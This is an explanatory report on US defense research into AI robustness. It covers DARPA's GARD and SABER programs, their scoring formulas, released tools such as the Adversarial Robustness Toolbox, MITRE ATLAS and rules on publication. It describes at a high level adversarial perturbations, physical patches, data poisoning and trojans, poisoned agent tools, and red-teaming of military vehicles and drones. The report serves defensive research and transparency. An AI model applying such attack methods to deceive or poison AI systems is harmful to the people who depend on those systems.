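Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Pentagon. GARD's teams worked mainly on deception attacks, in which someone manipulates a model's input to cause a mistake, whereas TrojAI's teams looked for behavior hidden inside a model. Universities developed most of the defenses, and companies with defense contracts built most of the software for testing them. DARPA put the main tools online in 2021. By 2026 the toolbox that IBM had started before the program still had active developers, but the testbed that contractors built for GARD showed few signs of use.

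### Measuring a defense against deception

DARPA's solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), called for defenses that would work against broad classes of attack, because existing ones worked only against particular attacks. An attacker may fool a model by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice, or by putting stickers on a street sign. GARD also covered poisoned training data, which is one way to plant a trojan. Every team developing defenses had to protect models that handle still images and models that handle audio, video or both. Other researchers would work on a theory of why models are vulnerable. DARPA planned four years of work starting in December 2019.

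DARPA separated the people who built defenses from those who built the tests. No organization could do both, and a government evaluator ran the main tests. The evaluator's main score was the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers:

Defense figure of merit = (M − P) / (N − P)

Here N is the model's accuracy without an attack, P is its accuracy under attack with no defense, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense. A companion score, (M − P) / (B − P), compares the new defense with an existing one, where B is the accuracy under attack with the existing defense. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time without an attack, 10% under attack, 30% with the existing defense and 50% with the new one. The new defense recovers half of the lost accuracy, so it scores 0.5. It recovers twice as much as the existing defense, so its companion score is 2.

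By the last phase, DARPA wanted image defenses to score above 0.95, with a companion score above 3. For audio and video it wanted a companion score above 100, which is possible only if the existing defense recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy. These scores all depend on which attack the evaluator chooses. A defense can score close to 1 against a known attack and still fail against an attack designed to get around that defense.

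### A promise not to restrict fundamental research

DARPA expected that teams could meet GARD's goals through fundamental research, and for such awards it did "not anticipate applying publication restrictions of any kind". It listed publications among the deliverables for the teams working on theory and defenses, and in the second phase the theory teams had to write at least two papers with general results for the research community. Every team had to give DARPA its source code and sample input data, and the testing team had to produce a testbed that other organizations could use. Foreign organizations could take part if they complied with export law and any applicable security rules.

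DARPA kept the right to restrict an award if the research was likely to reveal critical military performance or manufacturing technologies, almost the same exception as in the Pentagon's 2008 memorandum. A team under a restricted award would need DARPA's permission before publishing results. Proposers could argue that their work was fundamental, but the government alone chose the type of award and set the terms. If a promising proposal fell outside fundamental research, DARPA would either negotiate a different statement of work or require the proposer to accept restrictions.

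If a university worked under a company whose work was restricted, the company had to explain in its proposal why the university's work was fundamental research. Any work that stopped being fundamental during the project would come under the Pentagon's rules for safeguarding controlled information.

The program's scope made restrictions unlikely. DARPA excluded military datasets and attacks on military and other government systems, and the test scenarios were not to imitate any particular operational system. A team that tested a defense on public photographs would therefore have little to reveal about how a military system performs. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said in a 2023 Open Source Initiative interview, *How to secure AI systems*, that all the program's research was open source and available to everyone.

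### Why GARD's teams could not invent attacks

GARD was also to "rely exclusively on published attacks". Its researchers could not develop new attacks to advance their own work, and if the literature did not contain enough attacks for a project, the government would negotiate changes to the statement of work. TrojAI also excluded new attacks.

DARPA gave no reason for the rule in the solicitation, but it probably made publication easier. Adversaries can already read about a published attack, so a paper on defending against it gives them little help. A new attack is more sensitive because one that works on a public image classifier may also work on a military system with a similar design, and an official could cite that possibility to argue for restricting the paper.

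The rule also makes it harder to find out whether a defense works. DARPA described an arms race in which researchers answer each new defense with an attack that gets past it. An attack published before a defense cannot have been designed to defeat it. To learn how the defense would fare against a capable enemy, someone has to study how it works and then design an attack for it. GARD's testing team could adapt published attacks to new conditions, such as by moving an attack from digital images to physical objects, and later tests were to combine several attacks. Changing a known attack to exploit a weakness in one particular defense could count as adaptation or as invention, and the solicitation has no test for telling them apart.

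The rule caused more difficulty where little research had been published. In 2019 DARPA knew of no published attacks on audio systems that worked in the physical world, and none that targeted several sensors at once, though it planned to explore such simultaneous attacks in later phases. Read strictly, the rule would have required GARD's teams to wait for someone outside the program to invent simultaneous attacks.

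Civilian researchers could fill part of this gap because the rule did not bind them, and GARD's testing team had to add new attacks as outsiders published them. But civilians could do little about attacks on military sensors or deployed systems, which they could not access. In January 2022, after interviewing Draper, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that a related program would address the military more specifically.

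GARD also had little to do with the systems that concern many safety researchers now. Its solicitation, issued well before chatbots came into wide use, made work on text optional. It excluded the theft of private data from models, and methods that only detect an attack without helping the model withstand it.

### The tools DARPA released in 2021

In December 2021 DARPA (2021) announced a public collection of tools from researchers at IBM, the defense contractor Two Six Technologies, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Draper compared the release to open testing in cryptography, which had improved the technology.

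The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library of attacks and defenses. Researchers can use it to run a standard attack on a model without rebuilding the attack from a paper. It covers altered inputs and poisoned training data, as well as two threats outside GARD's scope: copying a model by sending it many queries, and extracting private information about its training data. ART is broader than GARD because IBM had started it earlier for other purposes. DARPA paid to add datasets and ways of evaluating defenses.

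Armory, from Two Six Technologies, runs complete experiments. It takes many of its attacks from ART and tests a defense against them in a fixed scenario that other researchers can repeat or change. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that ART was for people who build AI systems and Armory was for people who test them, including those who bought a system from someone else. He also hoped that insurers and policymakers could use such measurements to judge how vulnerable a self-driving car is.

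APRICOT is a dataset for studying adversarial patches, which are patterns placed on or near an object to mislead an object detector. Physical attacks are hard to compare because their results depend on angle, distance and lighting. With a common dataset, teams can test their defenses on the same patches without printing and photographing their own.

Google Research contributed tutorials and a set of "test dummies", defenses its researchers knew to be broken. Each uses a common idea for protecting a model. Students look for the flaw to learn how to avoid overrating their own defenses. This is useful because, as DARPA noted, developers often believe a defense works against many attacks, then find that it fails when an attack changes slightly.

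Draper had reasons for releasing all this besides helping researchers. He argued that DARPA had to protect civilian systems as well as military ones, because an enemy could paralyze a city by making privately owned self-driving cars crash. His other reason was that software crosses borders, so securing an American program does little good if it depends on a vulnerable Canadian one. IBM's team in Ireland did some of the main work on ART.

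### Who maintains the tools in 2026

DARPA expected its funding to end in 2024 and hoped that an international community would continue the work. Draper expected IBM to lead the work on ART and Two Six Technologies to lead the work on Armory.

ART has done fairly well. IBM gave the project to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, but IBM's team still leads development, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox Home* lists it as a "graduate" project, the foundation's status for mature software. In March 2026, Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* counted more than 55 attacks and 30 defenses and dated version 1.20.1 to July 2025. About 6,000 people had bookmarked the code on GitHub by June 2026, when OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* put the last update 180 days earlier.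 Bookmarks are a poor measure of use, but people were clearly still interested in the toolbox.

Armory has fared much worse. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* lists a release in October 2023. When Ecosyste.ms checked the project in August and September 2025, nobody had added code since January 19, 2024, and 73 reported problems or requests were still open. Two Six Technologies also published a successor, armory-library. DepScope's *armory-library* shows about three downloads a week in May 2026. That count would miss copies inside a company or a military network, but it gives no sign of an active public community.

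The difference probably has a lot to do with each tool's origins. IBM had its own reasons to develop ART before DARPA funded it, and those reasons remained after the grant ended. Two Six Technologies developed Armory around GARD's evaluations, and its release notes refer to them by number. Once the evaluations stopped, the developers had less reason to fix bugs or keep up with changes in other software. Armory's code is still under the MIT license, so a civilian researcher can revive it, but repairing an old testbed takes time and rarely leads to a paper.

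### The handover to the Chief Digital and AI Office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), set up in 2022, promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said DARPA had given CDAO some of the program's tools. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, he said the open-source tools would go to the wider community, while CDAO could have them "customized for DOD use cases and needs". The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.

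CDAO already had a project that could take the tools, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which provides software for testing AI models across the department. *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022) reported that CDAO asked companies for prototypes in November 2022. The project began with models that classify images or locate objects in them. Many military testers knew little about AI, and separate programs were building tools that did not work together.

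A set of slides that CDAO cleared for public release, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), lists JATIC's tools in February of that year:

| Tool | Developer | Purpose | Marked as already open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM | Attacks and defenses | Yes |
| Armory | Two Six Technologies | Testing defenses at scale | Yes |
| XAI Toolkit | Kitware | Showing which parts of an image affect a prediction | Yes |
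| rAI Toolbox | MIT | Testing models on altered data | Yes |
| Nebari | Quansight | Shared platform for data science | Yes |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Kitware | Simulating realistic image problems | No |
| JATIC toolbox | MIT | Making the tools work together | No |
| Dataset analysis metrics library | ARiA | Measuring similarity and drift in datasets | No |
| Terminus | MORSE Corp | Dividing data for training and testing | No |
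| RealLabel | MORSE Corp | Finding mislabeled data | No |
| Gradient | MORSE Corp | Producing test reports as slides | No |

Users could get the full collection only by registering on JATIC's code server with an email address from the military, another part of the government, or a research center that works mainly for the government. A civilian researcher at an ordinary university could download ART from GitHub but could not see how CDAO's contractors had connected it to the other tools.

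The public part of JATIC has grown since then. The software company Kitware has released the Natural Robustness Toolkit, according to its *CDAO JATIC*. The toolkit came out of research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. It alters images to imitate problems with particular sensors, so testers can see whether a model still works. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite* is a public application. Its developers originally wrote it to bring all the JATIC tools together and have since broadened it.

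IBM's customized version of ART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART), is also public. It contains a smaller set of attacks that its developers chose for defense use. The documentation sorts these attacks by whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make, and how much the attacker must know about the model. HEART also offers an application for testers who write little code. Civilian researchers can therefore read the code and see which attacks IBM considers most relevant to military testing, though the list does not show which ones succeeded against a military model.

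A common interface called MAITE lets testers combine public code with restricted data. *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation*, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, defines standard forms for datasets, models, performance measures and other parts of a test. Any part that follows the standard can replace another of the same kind. A university can run a test on public photographs, and a military office can run the same test on controlled sensor images without showing them to anyone outside. The university does not receive the military result, which may also be controlled.

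CDAO also shares general lessons without the evidence behind them. In the 2024 slides, it advised testers to save some data for later because they would almost certainly make mistakes when first dividing data between training and testing. The slides do not identify the systems or failures that led to this advice, so outside researchers cannot check how often the problem occurred or how much harm it did.

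CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* still listed JATIC in March 2026, along with four public guides to testing AI models, whole systems, people's use of them, and performance in the field. The Pentagon moved CDAO under its research and engineering chief in August 2025, and a January 2026 strategy emphasized speed, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the division responsible for building trust in AI through testing and monitoring had filled only three of its 10 positions as of February 2026. A short-handed office has less time to clear software for public release and answer outsiders' questions, though these vacancies do not show that JATIC lost staff.

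### How contractors decide what to release

A contractor may keep work private even when the government would let it publish. Large research contractors usually review papers and software before employees can share them. The reviewers check which contracts paid for the work, whether a sponsor must approve its release, and whether export law applies. They also look for clients' private information and for ideas the company may want to patent or sell. Many organizations then put a release mark and a number on the approved version.

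The Software Engineering Institute's sections of TrojAI's final report carry such a mark. MITRE puts "Approved for Public Release" and a document number on its web pages, such as 26-1026 on an announcement by Cunningham (2026). MITRE's mark differs from a government distribution statement. A reader can infer from it that someone approved the published version, but not whether the reviewers removed anything or how long they took. One MITRE page from February 2026 has a number beginning with 25, so the first two digits, which appear to give the year, are not a reliable guide to the date of review.

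Contractors often begin work in a restricted setting and have to take extra steps to publish it. SRI, one of TrojAI's main contractors, has a code server that it describes as compliant with arms-export rules and the standards for controlled unclassified information. The server lets SRI accept sensitive projects, but a researcher who wants to publish a harmless program must copy it to a public site and confirm that the copy contains no controlled material. SRI's researchers did release code from TrojAI, so these steps don't always prevent publication.

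Ownership can complicate a release. Under the usual defense terms, a company keeps the copyright in software it writes and gives the government a license, which is broader when the government has paid for all the work. That license does not let the public use the code. Anyone can use Kitware's XAI Toolkit and Natural Robustness Toolkit for free because the company released them under open-source terms. A company that owns a program for testing satellite image classifiers may have no right to publish the images used to develop it, since those may belong to someone else.

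Commercial interests can favor either publishing software or keeping it proprietary. Kitware has long published its software and earns money by developing it for customers. It received $2.2 million under a second JATIC award for a year of further work on both toolkits. Another contractor, MetroStar, supports JATIC with a data platform called Onyx. MetroStar's *Integrating AI into Government Agencies* describes Onyx as proprietary, although the company built it entirely from free and open-source technologies. Civilian researchers can find a proprietary product as hard to examine as one the government controls, and no agency has to justify the restriction.

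### MITRE ATLAS: a public catalogue and private incident reports

MITRE publishes some of its knowledge about attacks on AI and shares the rest only with members of a group. Its public ATLAS catalogue describes attackers' goals and techniques, and is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. By November 2025, ATLAS had 16 categories of attacker goals, called tactics, and 84 techniques, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The security company Zenity had helped add 14 techniques concerning AI agents that October. The February 2026 version added more techniques, including one in which an attacker publishes a poisoned tool for agents to use.

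MITRE also publishes case studies and investigations. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human supervision. It matches attacks on OpenClaw to entries in the catalogue and identifies techniques that attackers depend on and that defenders would do well to focus on. The incident report is public. In May 2026 Cunningham announced more techniques, defenses and case studies, and a filter that sorts techniques by maturity.

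The incident-sharing service, which MITRE launched in October 2024, has different terms. According to MITRE, anyone can report an attack on an AI system or a failure in one, but only trusted contributors receive the protected and anonymized data. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) describes organizations submitting incidents in exchange for membership. MITRE worked on the project with Microsoft, Intel, JPMorgan Chase and the AI security company HiddenLayer, among others.

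An incident report can cover the AI system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. MITRE chose a standard format that security software can already read. In *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2024), MITRE compared its role with its work on CVE, the list of known software flaws. Anyone can search CVE, but a civilian safety researcher with no incident to report may be unable to access the AI incident data.

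A researcher can learn from ATLAS that a certain attack is possible and how it works. The private reports are better evidence of how often it happens, which organizations it affects, and whether defenders notice. These details help researchers decide which problem to study first. Without them, a university may spend years on a publishable attack that companies rarely see, and never hear about a less interesting one that regularly succeeds.

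MITRE has good reasons to keep the reports private. A company that discloses an attack on its AI system may lose customers or face a lawsuit, so it probably wouldn't report one if anyone could read the report. Removing the company's name may not be enough, since a few details about an unusual AI system can identify its owner. MITRE could publish yearly counts for each attack technique, but with a small membership even a count might identify one company.

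Some of the private information does reach the public catalogue. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems* (2024) set out plans to add case studies and describe defenses based on documented incidents, and asked companies for money, expertise and data. Sixteen members supported the work in 2024. For the following year, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) planned to speed up incident sharing, add findings from real attacks to ATLAS, and write vulnerability reports that others could reproduce. Seventeen members took part, according to the Center's *2025 Impact Report*. Members help pay for a catalogue that everyone can use, and their choices about which incidents to report affect what MITRE can add to it.

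## SABER: tests of battlefield AI under prepublication review

In March 2025 DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a two-year program in which contractors help attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones that the military may soon use. SABER's contractors work on military systems and need DARPA's permission to publish anything about the program, whereas researchers in the earlier GARD program worked without military data and could generally publish freely. By December 2026 at least three companies had SABER contracts, worth about $12.6 million in total, but no results appear to be public.

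### Taking laboratory attacks into the field

Researchers have often fooled AI models, but usually with complete control over the input and full access to the model's weights. In its solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA treats these results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve and calls it an open question whether attacks come close to that bound in practice. A printed pattern that fools an object detector in a laboratory may fail outdoors because of glare, bad weather or the camera's angle. An attacker in the field also has to steal the model or attack without access to it. On the program's web page, *SABER*, DARPA says the security risks of battlefield AI remain "largely unknown".

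To measure those risks, DARPA is building a red team, a group that attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Several contractors develop attack techniques, and one combines everyone's work into a toolkit. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and other federally funded research centers, carries out the attacks. "Blue teams" that already have government funding for other work supply the vehicles and drones.

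The red team may use physical objects, attacks on the AI model, hacking, and electronic warfare, which here means using electromagnetic energy to interfere with sensors. Every attack has to work through the system's AI, so taking direct control of a vehicle's steering, for example, is out of scope. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, program manager Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), he said that nobody had fully explored how an adversary might combine such weaknesses.

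SABER has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle crossing terrain to a destination. In the second, it tries to make autonomous drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. Each exercise includes four week-long experiments, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment and adds the contractors' new tools after that.

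The red team begins without passwords, model weights or hidden access to the system. DARPA said in its answers to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), that it would also vary how much the team knows, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. Comparing these conditions could show how much an attack depends on inside information, which published experiments often assume the attacker has.

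DARPA limited SABER to discriminative models, which interpret data, for example by recognizing a truck in an image. It excluded generative models, including the large language models that many civilian safety researchers now study. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming generative models but was not focused on how older kinds of machine learning work inside battlefield systems.

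SABER does not develop defenses either. The red team will share feedback with the blue teams, but making the blue teams' systems more robust is outside the program. Some public descriptions suggest otherwise. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) has "defend" in its title but describes work on finding vulnerabilities. Even if DARPA released everything from SABER, civilian researchers would not get a new collection of defenses like the one in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

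### Publication only with DARPA's approval

DARPA decided before it received any proposals that SABER would not be fundamental research. It expected either that fundamental research could not meet the program's goals, or that the work would very likely fall under an exception for critical military technology. GARD had much the same exception, but DARPA had reserved it for individual awards. DARPA expected every SABER award to require contractors to get permission before publishing "any information or results relative to the program". It offered contracts and "other transactions", a more flexible type of agreement, but no grants.

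One bidder asked whether university subcontractors could do fundamental research without publication restrictions. DARPA replied that any publication would need its review and approval, because SABER is a "non-fundamental research program". Under GARD, a company doing restricted work could argue in its proposal that its university partner's share was fundamental, but DARPA did not offer SABER's bidders that option.

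The difference matters most for harmless work. Suppose a university team studies how sunlight changes the colors of printed patterns and tests the patterns on a public image classifier. As a subcontractor under GARD, the team would have had a good case for publishing freely, but under SABER it needs DARPA's approval to publish, even if nobody on the team works with military vehicles. DARPA may well approve such a paper, but the team cannot promise a graduate student that the paper will be approved.

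DARPA expected SABER's work to take place at three levels: unclassified, controlled unclassified information (CUI) and Secret. It told bidders that they could probably use unclassified settings for a good amount of the research between experiments. They still need approval to publish that research.

Anyone who attends an experiment must hold a Secret clearance or higher. Each prime contractor must be a US organization with at least three cleared US citizens in key management positions. In the solicitation, DARPA asked for a plan to have enough sites approved for Secret work within 90 days of the award. It later told bidders that a prime contractor must be able to store Secret data before the award. A university group without cleared staff could therefore join only as a subcontractor and could not attend the experiments.

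DARPA barred non-US organizations from taking part. Foreign professors and students at US universities may join a subcontract only if they count as "US persons", which includes permanent residents. Even then, they may not work on the parts that are classified or involve controlled unclassified information (CUI).

The program's security classification guide is itself CUI. DARPA would send it only to eligible organizations that supplied a cybersecurity score or assessment and requested the guide by March 31, 2025, 19 days after the solicitation came out. When a bidder asked when classified work would begin, DARPA told it only to request the guide. In slides that DARPA cleared for public release, titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) marked one "tear line" for CUI and another for classified material, but no public document lists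 what falls on either side of them. Outsiders can't tell whether a vehicle's speed under attack is Secret, CUI, or unclassified and waiting for approval, so they can't judge whether DARPA has classified too much.

### How DARPA scores an attack

DARPA has published the formula it uses to measure SABER's success, called the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

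P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. In the ground exercise, performance means average speed, so a vehicle that slows from 10 kilometers an hour to 8 has a P of 0.8. T is the time needed to generate and deliver the attack, and C is the cost. The evaluators scale both to between 0 and 1. The weights θP, θT and θC reflect how much each quantity matters in the operation, and according to Bastian's slides they add up to 1. More damaging, faster or cheaper attacks raise the score.

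In the drone exercise, performance is the share of missions that succeed. One of Bastian's slides instead divides the failure rate by the success rate. Taken literally, that formula would lower the red team's score as more drones failed, so DARPA probably intends the definition in the solicitation.

The first experiment in each exercise sets a baseline. DARPA wants the score to be 10% above the baseline in the third month, 20% above it in the sixth and 40% above it in the ninth. Suppose that each weight is one third and that in the first experiment P is 0.8 and T and C are both 0.5. The score is then 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. If time and cost stay the same, the red team needs these results:

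| Month of exercise | Target | ARTE | P needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 10% above baseline | 1.83 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 20% above baseline | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 40% above baseline | 2.33 | 0.29 |

In the first experiment, the attack cuts the vehicle's speed by a fifth. To reach the final target through lost speed alone, it would have to cut speed by about 71%. The red team could also reach that target without slowing the vehicle any further, by reducing T and C to about 0.24 each. If DARPA announced only that ARTE had risen by 40%, outsiders could not tell whether the attacks had become more damaging or just faster and cheaper.

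The weights also make a large difference. With the same starting values, a 40% rise requires a P of about 0.54 if performance has a weight of 0.8 and time and cost have 0.1 each. If performance has a weight of 0.2 and time and cost have 0.4 each, P has to fall to zero, so the red team would have to stop the vehicle completely.

A high score does not guarantee that an attack works. With equal weights, an attack that takes almost no time or money and has no effect scores close to 3, higher than the 2.33 in the table. DARPA designed the metric to show trade-offs among several workable attacks rather than to pick a single winner, so its evaluators presumably look at P, T and C separately, and outsiders would need to do the same.

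DARPA planned to decide after each baseline experiment how to scale time and cost, and said the weights might change between the two exercises. As of December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have released the weights, the scaling, the baselines or any measured values of P, T and C.

A rising score would also be weak evidence that the new tools caused the increase. Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the latest techniques can assess battlefield systems more effectively than one without them. But SABER's red team attacks the same kind of system for nine months, and would probably improve with practice even if it kept its original tools. The score could also change because the blue teams receive feedback and may fix some weaknesses, or because the ground vehicles face increasingly difficult terrain.

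The government team also plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects. In GARD, by contrast, DARPA did not let any organization build both the defenses and the tests. SABER's arrangement makes sense for secret work on scarce military equipment, but it means that the people who run the attacks assess their own performance. Independent researchers could look for errors if they had the test plans and raw measurements.

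### Contracts and progress by December 2026

DARPA received 51 bids. Lockheed Martin won a contract worth up to $4,699,075 (HigherGov, *HR001126CE029*, 2026), and BAE Systems one worth up to $3,888,370 (HigherGov, *HR001126CE030*, 2026). Both run from February 1, 2026 to January 31, 2028, about three months later than DARPA had planned. In May, Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner (*Kitware Awarded $4M DARPA SABER Contract to Evaluate AI-Enabled Battlefield Systems*, 2026). There may be other unannounced contracts, and the public records do not identify any university subcontractors.

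HigherGov's records list the purchasing procedure as "basic research". Basic research is normally open, but here the label describes how the government ran the competition and does not give the contractors a right to publish. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reproduces the award notice for BAE Systems, in which DARPA explained that "significant research uncertainties" made it impossible to set a fixed price. DARPA regards the work as uncertain research but restricts it because of what the results may reveal.

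Kitware's announcement is the most detailed public account from a contractor. The company is developing physical attack techniques and will take part in field tests. It plans to look for weaknesses at every stage, from the sensor data to the AI's decisions and the vehicle's actions. The announcement does not identify the vehicles or describe specific techniques. Kitware publishes much of its other software, so it probably withheld these details more because of SABER's terms than out of habit.

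DARPA's 24-month schedule allows four months for preparation, followed by the ground exercise, the drone exercise and two months to finish up. If work began on February 1, 2026, the red team should have attacked the ground vehicle in June, August and November. The fourth ground experiment would follow in February 2027, and the drone exercise would run from March to November of that year. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York, with the West Coast exercise first. No public report confirms that any of the experiments has taken place.

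There also appears to be no published paper that credits SABER. The program is young, and contractors that have attended only a few experiments may not have written anything yet. DARPA could also be reviewing papers or have turned some down. It does not publish a list of requests and decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether its review explains the lack of papers.

### The case for restriction and its limits

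DARPA's case for secrecy is strongest when a result concerns a particular system. For SABER, it chose vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. If a paper reported that a specific attack halves a vehicle's speed, an enemy could skip the expensive search for a weakness and start preparing that attack. The developers might need months to retrain the model or replace a sensor, and SABER does not cover that work. Even a report of a failed attack would help an enemy by ruling out one option.

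The red team's tools may also be useful for attacking enemy systems. DARPA told bidders that ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones were "certainly within scope", and named US Cyber Command among the organizations that could take over the program's results. If the United States wants to use these techniques against enemy drones, publishing them would help the enemy prepare. DARPA did not give this as a reason for the publication rule, but it would justify keeping some techniques secret even after the blue teams had fixed their own systems.

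These reasons apply much less to SABER's underlying question of whether laboratory attacks work in the field. Civilian researchers are studying it too, mainly on self-driving cars. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) surveys attacks on these cars' perception systems and cites experiments with physical attacks going back to at least 2019. It treats attacks on several sensors at once as an emerging threat, and DARPA likewise told bidders that SABER's red team would have to handle multiple sensors.

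*Beyond Crash* (2026) calls for testing attacks under realistic physical conditions and judging them by where the car ends up, as well as by whether its model misreads a single image. Its own physical tests used a Donkey Car, a small-scale self-driving car. SABER's red team has military vehicles and drones, electronic warfare equipment and at least a week for each experiment. Few civilian laboratories could afford a comparable test, so SABER's results would be hard to replace.

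The first experiment in each exercise would probably be the most useful to civilians, because the red team uses only existing techniques. If an attack cut an object detector's accuracy by 80% in the laboratory but by only 10% outdoors, companies that make delivery robots or farm vehicles could give it less attention and concentrate on attacks that work in real conditions. They could not learn this from ARTE alone, since it compares the red team only with its own earlier performance. They would also need laboratory results for the same attacks on the same model.

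DARPA could publish how much effectiveness the attacks lose outdoors on average, without naming the vehicle or saying which attacks worked. But the program has only two kinds of system, so even an average would give an enemy some idea of how vulnerable each one is. It would be safer to publish the average after the developers have fixed the weaknesses, provided that someone pays for the repairs and checks them.

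Tests on other vehicles may be easier to release. DARPA told contractors to be ready to practice on substitute systems of their own. Results from an ordinary commercial vehicle would reveal less about a military one but could still show how glare, distance and movement weaken an attack. DARPA has a good reason to withhold measurements taken on the military systems, but a much weaker reason to control publication of unclassified work on public models and commercial equipment. DARPA can approve such papers under its rule, and its decisions over the next two years will show how strictly it applies that rule.

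Access to other defense-funded work on red-teaming can vary widely. The Department of Defense funded *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a general paper from the Software Engineering Institute that anyone may read. It treats AI red-teaming as a specialized form of the red-teaming long used in cybersecurity. At a March 2026 workshop, the session on AI red-teaming was open only to people with access to sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence that requires approval beyond an ordinary clearance. The workshop's public agenda, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *RAAINS26 Agenda* (2026), lists only the session's speakers and talk titles. One talk was on the security of open-weight language models, which anyone can download. The speaker may have discussed secret uses or test results, or may have shared a session with people who did.

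Secrecy about SABER could also leave civilian companies unaware of flaws in their products. In a question to DARPA, one bidder called the ground vehicle RACER, the name of an earlier DARPA program on fast off-road driving. DARPA answered without confirming or correcting the name. DARPA describes RACER's technology as suitable for both military and commercial use, and several companies have grown out of the program. If SABER's vehicle uses RACER software, a weakness that the red team finds may also exist in the vehicles those companies sell. Secrecy would make the weakness harder for an enemy to exploit, but the companies could not fix it unless they found it themselves or the government told them privately.

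## Pentagon test reports on AI systems

SABER's measurements remain unpublished, but other Pentagon offices publish test results. One has issued yearly findings on weapons for decades. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced in January 2025 that medical staff had found more than 800 possible problems with language models for military medicine. Neither office has told civilian researchers much about how AI systems fail. Officials can withhold findings from the weapons report by marking them controlled unclassified information (CUI), although the best-known example concerns a fighter jet rather than an AI system. Officials have not publicly given CUI as the reason for withholding anything from the medical exercise.

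### A second edition for Congress

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in combat or in testing. The M16 rifle, for example, had jammed in soldiers' hands in Vietnam. An operational test is a field test under realistic combat conditions to show whether typical military users could rely on the weapon in war. The armed services run most of these tests, and DOT&E reviews their plans and evaluates the results independently. Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the director to send Congress a report on the year's testing by January 31.

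In December 2021 the Pentagon's acting test director, Raymond O'Toole, announced that the next report would have two versions, one for the public and one with controlled unclassified information (CUI) for only lawmakers and people inside the department, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs raising transparency concerns* (2021). O'Toole wanted Congress and the secretary to have "the test evaluation details that shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands". The law at the time required an unclassified version only when the director submitted a classified report, and it did not mention CUI.

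The public version came out on January 27, 2022. Two weeks later, 12 groups with very different politics, including the National Taxpayers Union and the antiwar group CODEPINK, wrote to the director, Nickolas Guertin. Their letter, which the R Street Institute (2022) posted, objected that DOT&E had labeled many critical findings as CUI. They asked Guertin to stop producing CUI annexes and publish everything that was unclassified, according to *Coalition Calls for Transparency in DOT&E's Annual Weapons Testing Report* from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that signed the letter.

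POGO then obtained and released the CUI version, so outsiders could compare the two. Inside Defense reported that the CUI version had more detail on the F-35 fighter's poor performance, including an average availability rate of 61%, below the Pentagon's goal. That figure might help an enemy estimate how many F-35s could fly on a given day, but it doesn't reveal how to shoot one down. It also matters a great deal to anyone judging whether the program is worth its cost. POGO chose this example to embarrass the Pentagon, so other parts of the CUI version may have been more sensitive.

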